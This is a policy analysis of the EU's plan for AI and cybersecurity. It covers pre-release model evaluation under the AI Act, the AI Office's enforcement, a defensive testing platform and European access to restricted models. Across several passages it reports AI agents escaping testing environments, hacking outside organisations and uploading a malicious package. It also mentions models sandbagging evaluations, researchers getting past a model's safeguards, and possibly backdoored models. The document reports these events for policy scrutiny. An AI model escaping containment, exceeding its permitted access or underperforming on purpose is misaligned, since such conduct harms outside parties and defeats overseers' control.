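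These two accounts concern different problems. Regulation and investment affect whether Europe can build an AI industry, while enforcement affects whether its hospitals and power grids are secure. Somebody could consistently want lighter rules for AI start-ups and strict enforcement of NIS2 for electricity companies. The complaint about regulation also extends beyond AI law. According to *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson, Sochacka and Scipioni, 2026), members also adopted a report in July on a single optional tax regime, which would complement a proposal to let companies register once as an "EU Inc." that every Member State recognises. A start-up facing 27 sets of national rules may find it harder to grow and attract investors, so the two sides may partly be describing the same obstacle.

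Cutting rules would not get software patched, and a frontier model funded now would arrive long after the attacks the Commission expects, so neither remedy deals with the immediate danger.

### Why AI companies restrict their models

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of cybersecurity risks it called "unprecedented". Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers had similar tools. The Commission accepts that safety may justify such limits, and the EU's Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. The Commission objects mainly to the secrecy of the criteria and selection process.

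CEPS asks who counts as a defender, since early access went to large companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The European share was small at first. In May the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open source projects, believed it was the only participant based in the EU (Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence*). Restricting access can therefore be justified on safety grounds and still leave most European operators without help in the months when they need it.

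The companies also disagree with the Commission about when the AI Act's rules apply. Virkkunen maintains that providers must have advanced models evaluated before placing them on the EU market. Bertuzzi reports that technology companies dispute that the rules apply before launch. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the UK AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power. A company can show such an institute an unfinished model without giving evidence to an authority that may fine it, but it can also decline to do so, which is a drawback for the public.

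However, the companies do not oppose all binding rules. At the G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for a US-led international coalition to set binding safety standards and terms of access, according to the German Marshall Fund article. Their disagreement with the Commission is at least partly about who should write the rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues for a common system because, if Europe's procedures for access and evaluation differ from those of its partners, AI companies will have to go through several and defenders may wait longer for the tools.

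### What open source foundations ask for

Mike Milinkovich, who heads the Eclipse Foundation, argued in May that Europe should treat the security of open source software as shared infrastructure. He wants Europe to invest in every stage of repair, from finding flaws and reporting them privately to checking patches and helping organisations install them. He also wants it to support maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, often without pay.

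Milinkovich bases his argument on his foundation's month of work with Mythos. The foundation found that procedures, systems for checking results and human oversight mattered at least as much as the model. It also concluded that security teams can apply the same methods to cheaper models that anyone can buy. If that holds generally, skilled people and good testing systems are worth more than early access to the newest model. But Milinkovich gives no figures for flaws found or repaired, and a foundation like his would likely receive some of the money he asks for.

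The Commission's pilot campaign partly meets this request, but it relies on voluntary sponsors rather than assured funding. Companies have good reason to fund software they know they rely on, and some do. In November 2025 the Eclipse Foundation announced that Amazon Web Services had made a significant investment in its infrastructure, including a software registry that one of Amazon's own products uses. But a small library buried deep in other programs may have no sponsor, because the companies that depend on it may not know they do. Milinkovich places much of the risk with such users, who cannot list all the software they run or patch it quickly enough.

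The Center for Cybersecurity Policy would prefer the campaign to join existing industry efforts, such as the Linux Foundation's Akrites, rather than build a parallel scheme. Maintainers would then not have to deal with several organisations about the same flaw. It would also leave more of the work with groups that have largely American backers, whereas Milinkovich wants European public institutions and open source communities directly involved.

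### The five disputed points

The arguments over the plan come down to five questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. Who should examine frontier models before release, and with what authority? The Commission relies on the AI Act and a future European evaluation capacity, while the leading American companies have preferred an institute that cannot penalise them. Much depends on what the Act requires before launch and on whether Europe has enough qualified testers.

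2. Can Europeans obtain restricted models if no provider has to grant access? The Blueprint could succeed if companies mainly lack a reliable way to identify trustworthy European users. It would achieve much less if they, or the US government, simply do not want to extend access.

3. Does guidance make organisations patch faster? It can help a security team that does not know which of several hundred updates to install first. It does little for one that lacks staff or runs old equipment that it cannot safely interrupt.

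4. Can voluntary sponsors and AI tools relieve the maintainers of open source software? That requires them to take over more work than they create, since a maintainer still has to review every reported flaw and every proposed patch.

5. Does Europe need its own frontier models? The Commission says yes, on grounds of security and sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund article favours a mixture of European systems for sensitive uses and American ones elsewhere, and the Eclipse Foundation's experience suggests that cheaper models in good hands may already do much of the defensive work.

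## Evaluating AI models before release and testing them for defence

The Commission wants Europeans to evaluate how dangerous AI models are and whether their safeguards hold, and to test whether AI tools do particular defensive jobs well. An evaluator might remove a model's safeguards and try to make it break into a company network. A hospital would want to know whether the same model can find flaws in its patient records system without crashing it. A good result in one exercise is weak evidence of a good result in the other, because a model that is very good at repairing software may be just as good at attacking it.

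The European Commission says that evaluating AI models before release and testing them for defence require different skills and resources. It therefore promises an EU evaluation capacity under Key Action 1 and a secure testing platform under Key Action 3. Only evaluation involves legal duties, which apply to the companies that develop the most capable models.

### What a provider must do before release

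The AI Act defines systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider must assess and reduce these risks, and notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, which sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. A provider that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies.

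According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the provider starts with a framework that describes how it will assess and reduce risks, who is responsible and what level of risk it would accept. It must confirm this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

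During development, the provider runs light evaluations, such as automated ones, at points it has chosen in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. Before launch, it must complete the full process: identify the risks, build scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluate the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also sends the AI Office a Model Report that documents the risks, evaluations and safeguards. After launch, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

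The Code lists four risks that every provider who signs it must consider, including "cyber offence". This is the risk that a model could make large, sophisticated cyberattacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging, for instance by automatically finding flaws and writing exploits. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

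The Code requires evaluators to draw out what a model can really do, with at least the skill and tools of the attackers in the scenario. If a criminal group would give the model hacking software and let it try all night, a short series of questions and answers is not enough. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately performing badly. If a provider relies on safeguards to judge a risk acceptable, evaluators must also test those safeguards by attacking them.

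Under the Code, evaluators should have adequate computing power and staff, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and evaluation methods. More time lets evaluators design their own tests and repeat those with doubtful results, but it also occupies the provider's staff and can delay a release.

The provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors. But the Code does not set a level of hacking ability at which a provider may no longer release a model, so two providers could follow the same procedure, get the same results and make different decisions.

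### Where external evaluators enter

Appendix 3.5 of the Code is meant to stop providers from being the only judges of their own models. Besides evaluating a model internally, they must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it and give those outsiders adequate access, information and time. Providers may not store or analyse the outsiders' test runs without permission. Otherwise, a provider could learn the exact tests and train its next model to pass them.

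There are two exemptions. One applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no new kind of risk scenario. This suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A model that is better at hacking than any before it is very unlikely to qualify, so the exemption should not weaken scrutiny of the models that worry the Commission most.

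The second exemption applies when a provider searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty, but it can still release the model. The duty therefore has less effect when qualified evaluators are scarce. This is probably the best argument for Key Action 1, since a provider would find it harder to claim that no evaluator was available if a competent European body existed and could do the work.

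The European Commission explains that under Measure 7.4, providers must attach any available reports from external evaluations to the Model Report. The regulator, the AI Office, can then compare a company's account of its model with an outsider's. After launch, according to the Future of Life Institute, providers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models and must not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith.

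### The planned EU evaluation capacity and the criteria for evaluators

The planned EU capacity must cover cybersecurity and may cover other fields such as biotechnology. It would assess what models can do and whether providers' safeguards work, and give early warning of risks it finds. It would not be a conformity assessment body, which certifies products against legal requirements. A good result would help a provider make its case to the AI Office but would not decide the outcome.

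The Commission expects the same EU capacity to help providers comply and to support the AI Office's supervision. These roles could conflict. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the AI Office conducts evaluations and proceedings, requires the Office to consider an outside expert's contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months before appointing the expert to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the EU capacity evaluated a model for OpenAI in the spring, the AI Office would have to weigh that work carefully before appointing it to investigate OpenAI in the autumn. The Commission could avoid the problem by paying for the evaluations itself or by supporting several evaluators, but the Action Plan does not specify how the Commission will finance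 the work.

The call for organisations to set up the capacity is due in 2027, according to the factsheet, so it was not overdue in early December. On 16 November, the AI Office gave an update on the Action Plan to the Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives that advises on the AI Act. Uuk (2026) reports the update in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* but gives no details.

Work on the criteria for evaluators began before the Commission published the plan. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. Applicants had nine days to respond. The AI Office sought people who had done high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models, including tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or who had a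 strong publication record on the subject.

Appendix 3.5 already sets criteria for evaluators: expertise in the risk, technical experience, information security and protection of trade secrets. These criteria do not specify how independent evaluators must be, for example whether one may earn most of its income from a single AI company. Independence was one of the workshop's two subjects.

If the Commission's promised criteria for evaluators are too loose, a provider could hire a friendly or inexperienced firm. Very strict criteria could exclude most of the few organisations that do this work, and providers could then more often use the exemption for those that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Most leading evaluators are outside the EU, so the criteria will also affect how much Europe continues to rely on them. Strict criteria would make more sense once the new capacity is running,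 which the Commission expects in 2027 at the earliest.

### What the AI Office can demand

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the powers that the AI Office has held since 2 August 2026 build on one another. The Office first requests documents and information, and at this stage it can already fine a provider that does not answer, or answers incompletely or misleadingly. Later steps are compulsory evaluations and orders to change or withdraw a model.

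The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a large AI company, losing the European market for a model could cost more than the fine.

The new regulation on proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It gives the AI Office much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. The European Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves) and the infrastructure it runs on. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It may make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that the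 company cannot learn which weaknesses they are looking for.

Before fining a company, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are regular discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. It calls these the "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if they fall short. Starting with dialogue is sensible for a small regulator. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office needs experts to make good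 use of its right to inspect a model's weights. It can appoint them from outside, but it still needs enough specialists of its own to judge their work.

Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This extension should matter little for cyber risk, since the models with the strongest hacking abilities were released later.

### The dispute over models that are not yet on the market

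The technology companies' objection that the AI Act does not apply before launch raises two separate questions. The first is whether a provider has to do any safety work before launch. The Code requires signatories to finish their risk assessment before placing a model on the market. If a signatory launches a model without doing so, the AI Office can then act against it, even on a narrow reading of the law. The Commission's position that providers must notify it while a model is still in development also suggests that some duties start before launch.

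It is less clear whether the AI Office can act on something that happens during development, before the company has sold the model to anyone. Two incidents in the summer made this a practical problem. An OpenAI agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

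The Act exempts research, testing and development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell argued that nobody had imagined agents escaping when the law was written, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product put into service.

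An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Commission's argument has some support in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers effects on the EU market and public safety. An attack on a European company causes the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the definition describes the risks that providers must manage, and does not by itself cancel an exemption elsewhere in the law. Scannell's reading follows the exemption more closely, but the Commission's better fits the law's purpose, and a court would probably have to decide between them.

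Even if the Commission lost that argument, it could examine an incident once the company wanted to sell the model. The Code treats serious incidents and near misses as reasons to review a provider's safety framework, and one of its security rules calls for isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. A company that launched a model soon after such an escape would need to explain why its assessment still held. The Commission would not have this opportunity with models that a company uses only internally, which can be more capable than the ones it sells.

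The same dispute helps explain why laboratories have preferred the UK AI Security Institute, which Bertuzzi attributed to the institute's lack of regulatory power. The EU's new procedures have widened this difference in power. A company can agree with the UK institute on which version to share and for how long, whereas the AI Office can set the level of access and the deadline itself and use its findings in proceedings. The UK institute also has a stronger record of cyber evaluations than any EU body so far.

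A British evaluation can be useful under EU rules. The qualifications in Appendix 3.5 do not require evaluators to be in the EU, so the UK institute could count if it meets them. If the provider holds a report from the institute, it should send that report to the AI Office with the Model Report. Choosing the institute may therefore do more to delay the regulator's view of a company's model than to prevent it. The drawback for the EU is that the institute sets its own priorities and has no duty to evaluate the models or risks that matter most to Europeans.

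### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because outsiders rarely hear of accidents inside a laboratory unless someone reports them.

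The Commission's language then became sharper. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how far people can still monitor advanced models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Euronews reported that the experts saw leading laboratories investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and feared that many incidents went unreported.

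Five days later, Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but Euronews identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the AI Office had found the documents they voluntarily provided insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The question about external evaluation shows that the AI Office is checking compliance with the part of the Code on which Key Action 1 depends.

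In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response, according to a Rapporteur report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The additional questions suggest that the earlier answers left important gaps, though they may also reflect new concerns.

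On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the dispute over the exemption part of the case.

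By early December, the AI Office had used its power to ask questions but had announced no compulsory evaluation or fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case on untested law. But this approach relies heavily on the companies' own answers, as three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, point out in an open letter. According to Uuk, the letter calls for the EU to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as evaluation results and computing power. Key Action 1 would supply part of that capacity, but the AI Office may have to decide its first cases before the capacity exists.

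### How the secure testing platform should work

The testing platform is for organisations that want to use AI to defend their own systems, such as energy companies, banks, hospitals and public authorities. Before using a model on a real system, they could test how well it performs tasks such as scanning for flaws, repairing them, sorting alerts or responding to an intrusion.

Participants bring their own tools and access keys, the codes that identify them to a model's provider and let them use the model. They pay their own costs and remain responsible for their testing methods. ENISA decides who may take part, in coordination with the JRC, and combines the results. Everyone follows common rules on security and confidentiality.

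This arrangement keeps the public cost down and spares ENISA from negotiating a licence for every user. However, the platform does not give users access to models, so a regional hospital that cannot get into a provider's restricted programme will be unable to test the model offered through it. Smaller organisations may not be able to afford long tests, since an agent that works for hours can use a lot of paid computing time. The platform will probably attract large companies with security teams first, unless Member States or sector bodies pay for others.

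Letting participants choose their own methods also makes their results harder to compare. If two electricity companies test the same model, and one gives it ten minutes and a single attempt while the other gives it a day and specialist tools, their results will differ even if the model performs consistently. AISI's token limit similarly affected GPT-5.5's results. ENISA could make the combined results far more useful by asking every participant to record the model version, the time and computing power it used, the tools it had and the number of attempts. The Action Plan does not require this, but the platform's common rules would be a natural place for it.

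A few attempts are not enough to measure a tool's success rate precisely. If a tool succeeds in six attempts out of ten, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%, at 95% confidence. A single participant may be unable to make enough attempts to narrow this range. Several participants could narrow it by pooling their results, but only if they ran the same test under the same conditions.

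The Commission wants to reuse existing cyber ranges for the simulated networks, and to build new ones only in sectors that have none. Companies that pledge their own ranges may receive combined information from the tests in return, within the limits of confidentiality. Reuse makes sense because a realistic range is hard to build. A simulated power grid, for example, needs the same types of control equipment and software as a real one, and engineers who know how the parts interact. A range that an electricity company built to train its staff may already have these.

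Ranges from different companies may vary in quality and connect poorly with each other. A company also has reason to hold back its most accurate range, because an attacker could learn a lot about its real network from a faithful copy. The combined results may be too general to justify that risk. The platform could end up with many generic office networks and few good copies of the industrial systems that are hardest to patch.

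A successful test has no legal effect under the AI Act, because the platform is not meant to check models for compliance. Operators that put AI into critical infrastructure may also have to follow the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Until those rules apply, the platform could give operators practical evidence about a tool.

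In October, ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform, which was due by the end of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). Opening it on time would satisfy Key Action 3, but the number of operators that complete tests on it and then change what they use will be a better measure of progress.

### Testing Chinese open-weight models

ENISA and the JRC have begun testing models separately from the platform. According to Stanciuc, three EU officials confirmed to Politico in October that the two bodies were testing open-weight models from China. Neither body had spoken about the work before. Chinese laboratories lead in this type of model, so a European study of the best freely available AI would need to include them.

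The JRC's work is part of a wider study that also covers leading American and European systems. It examines what the models can do, their limits and their risks. The centre did not ask the Chinese developers for special access or a licence, and it runs the models on its own secure computers. The Commission does not plan to use them in its daily work. A second Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus, so the study should not be read as an evaluation of cyber risk under the AI Act.

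ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models, according to Stanciuc's account of an interview with its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar. The agency also has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it could compare the two groups on the same defensive tasks. This would show how much protection an organisation loses if it uses a model that it can download instead of waiting for a restricted one. Stanciuc reports no results from either body.

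Open-weight models are attractive to defenders partly because an organisation can run them on its own machines. It need not send details of its weaknesses to an outside provider, and no company or government can switch off a copy the organisation has downloaded. Tests are also easier to repeat because the weights stay the same, whereas a provider may update a commercial model between tests.

A model under local control can still be untrustworthy. It could have learned to write insecure code in certain situations or to overlook certain flaws, and its weights are too complex for anyone to find such behaviour by reading them. Tests can catch some of it but cannot prove that none remains. This applies to open-weight models from any country. A bank or ministry therefore has good reason to limit what the model can access and to have people check its patches.

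The tests can also help assess the threat from attackers, who can download the same files and remove the safeguards. If ENISA found that a freely available model could carry out an attack that only restricted models could carry out six months earlier, it could warn operators to patch sooner.

### What a simulated network can show about a real one

A cyber range can prove that an AI model has the skills to get through a well-defended simulated network. It can also show whether a defensive tool finds known flaws, how long it takes, and whether its patches break the services they are supposed to protect. Engineers can reset the network to repeat the test or give a different tool exactly the same problem. A tool can also make a disastrous mistake on the range, such as shutting down a hospital's records system, without harming patients.

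A tool that misses planted flaws on a tidy simulated network is unlikely to do better on a real one, where old equipment, forgotten machines and undocumented connections make the job harder. Operators could therefore use a range to reject weak products early. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the designers of a range can only copy the parts of a network they know about, and attackers often get in through forgotten parts.

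The mix of events on a test range matters as much as the equipment. A detection tool might detect 99% of attacks and wrongly raise the alarm for 1% of harmless events. On a range where half of all events are attacks, 99% of its alarms are correct. With the same error rates on a real network where one event in 10,000 is an attack, it produces about 100 false alarms for each genuine one. Only about 1% of its alarms are then correct, and staff may soon start to ignore it. Participants can reduce this problem by running the tool on long stretches of ordinary traffic as well as on staged attacks.

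Ranges also leave out much of what slows defenders down. In a simulation, a tool can install its patch at once, while a real operator may have to wait for approval and until it can safely stop the machines. A test that measures only how long a model takes to write a patch will therefore exaggerate how quickly the organisation becomes safe. The platform could have participants' own staff approve and install the fixes during an exercise, which would show them where the delays occur.

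The summer's escapes show that a range protects real systems only if its engineers isolate it well. The European platform is particularly hard to isolate because commercial models run on their providers' computers and participants need a connection to reach them. ENISA and the JRC would have to restrict that connection to the model provider, watch it for unexpected traffic and be able to cut it immediately. Open-weight models avoid the problem if the JRC runs them on machines with no outside connection.

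An operator satisfied with a tool's performance on the platform should still introduce it in stages. The operator could first let the tool read copies of system records and suggest actions, then compare those suggestions with what its security team would have done. It could next let the tool make small changes that staff can easily reverse, on systems whose failure would do little harm. If ENISA also collected the results of these trials, it could find out which of the platform's tests predicted how a tool would perform in use.

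## European access to restricted AI models

A European organisation can use or test a restricted model only if the model's provider agrees. The Commission uses the term "structured access" for a provider releasing a model to users it has vetted, on conditions the provider sets. Under Key Action 2, the Commission and ENISA are to write a Blueprint by the end of 2026 that explains how providers can give Europeans such access. In the three months before the plan, Anthropic and the US government decided between them who could work with Mythos, and at one point changed that decision overnight.

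### Who received Mythos in the spring

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to defensive work by organisations it had selected. The first partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would get the model.

European authorities had almost no access to Mythos Preview. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies that month, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI gained some insight into how the model worked but could not test it. By then the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and published its assessment.

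The Decoder attributes the difference to Europe's lack of a counterpart that could work with the laboratories at their technical level. The British institute had £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and a record of testing at least 16 models. The AI Office had over 125 staff in total but had struggled to fill leading posts. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic had not released Mythos on the EU market, so the binding obligations that come with a release did not yet apply. Both explanations are plausible, and publishing a list of access criteria would not have solved either problem.

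Some people thought the gap mattered less than the headlines implied. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, thought companies were already successfully patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By early June, organisations, including companies, had also spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

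Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. According to CPO Magazine, the company did not publish a full list at the time, but NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency were among those that confirmed they were joining. OpenAI had meanwhile promised EU bodies access to its GPT-5.5-Cyber model.

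Bloomberg reported on 2 June that ENISA would also get Mythos. An ENISA official confirmed to reporters that the agency did not have it yet, and the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source close to the talks gave Pisonero Hernández the same account in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, saying the priority was to agree on terms. The deal that the German Marshall Fund dates to early June was therefore an agreement in principle, and ENISA could not yet test the model.

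### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a US order banning foreign nationals from using the models, which led it to switch both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign staff, took effect immediately and came without details of the security concern.

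Accounts of the motive differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had a commercial interest in playing the matter down, but others can check this claim by repeating the test.

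Euronews (2026) links the controls to a finding by US security agencies that Mythos could identify exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also mentions anonymous reports of fears that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass, but treats them as unconfirmed. The US government never published the directive, so European organisations cannot tell what would trigger the next one.

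The cut-off did not end everyone's access to the older Mythos Preview. At least two early users, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Constantin counts ENISA among those cut off, although the agency had only been offered access and did not yet have it.

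American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore it for some of those that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The group included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web.

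The end of the controls had a limited effect on European access. The US government no longer required a licence, but it still had a say in who got Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government on extending the model to its other domestic and international partners. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported, and later dropped that restriction.

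### ENISA's access since September

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1, and cites an unnamed insider who said the British institute did not receive it either.

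Euronews reported in July that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. That report is hard to reconcile with the September announcement. Euronews may have meant that Anthropic had admitted the agency to the programme, not that the agency could already use the model.

OpenAI moved much faster than Anthropic. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it by the time Regnier spoke a week later. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had also received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The comparison is a little unfair, because ENISA already had a working arrangement with OpenAI but was negotiating its first with Anthropic.

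The Mythos talks still took a long time. The Commission's confirmation came 100 days after Bloomberg reported the offer, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. The parties spent some of the remaining time on the security terms, and Anthropic's discussions with Washington after 30 June may have taken up some of it. According to Techzine, Bloomberg's sources described months of argument over the nature and scope of the access. None of the parties has explained how the time was divided, so it is difficult to say how much of it a ready-made set of conditions would have saved.

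ENISA waited about five months, counting from April, which is within AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. A defender who waits that long for a restricted model may get it at about the time attackers can download something comparable. ENISA partly avoided this problem because it received Mythos 5 rather than the April version.

There is little sign that access has widened much since. ENISA's director told Politico that the agency also had advanced models from Google by October. Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have announced access to Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 (released in November) or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though ENISA may have unannounced access to some of them.

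Even less is public about access by national authorities and companies. Anthropic's June expansion must have brought in some European members, but there is no public count by country, and no Member State seems to have announced that its own cybersecurity agency has access to Mythos. The clearest change is that security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a trusted access programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, whereas Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. European companies no longer need an invitation, but they still do not know how likely they are to be accepted.

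### What the Blueprint is to contain

No public draft or final version of the Blueprint could be found as of 5 December 2026, although officials may be circulating a draft. The Commission's deadline is 31 December.

So far, only the Action Plan describes its planned contents. The European Commission wants criteria for different types of organisation, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. It makes sense to treat them differently. A security company with access can protect hundreds of customers, but it also holds details of their weaknesses. A researcher may want to publish results that an electricity company would keep secret. Small and medium-sized companies are not among the examples, and most would probably have to rely on a security company that qualifies.

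The Blueprint should also describe how to identify eligible organisations. For critical infrastructure, much of this work is already done, since national authorities keep lists of the organisations that NIS2 covers. An American provider could check an unfamiliar regional utility against such a list in minutes, rather than work out for itself whether the utility is genuine. Researchers and small security firms are harder to identify because no comparable list covers them.

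The security criteria are meant to ensure that access "does not pose undue risk". A criminal with stolen login details could use the same model as the defender, and scan records list flaws that have not been fixed. The model also needs to be contained. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the internet during a badly configured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Good criteria would therefore cover isolating the machines as well as vetting the staff.

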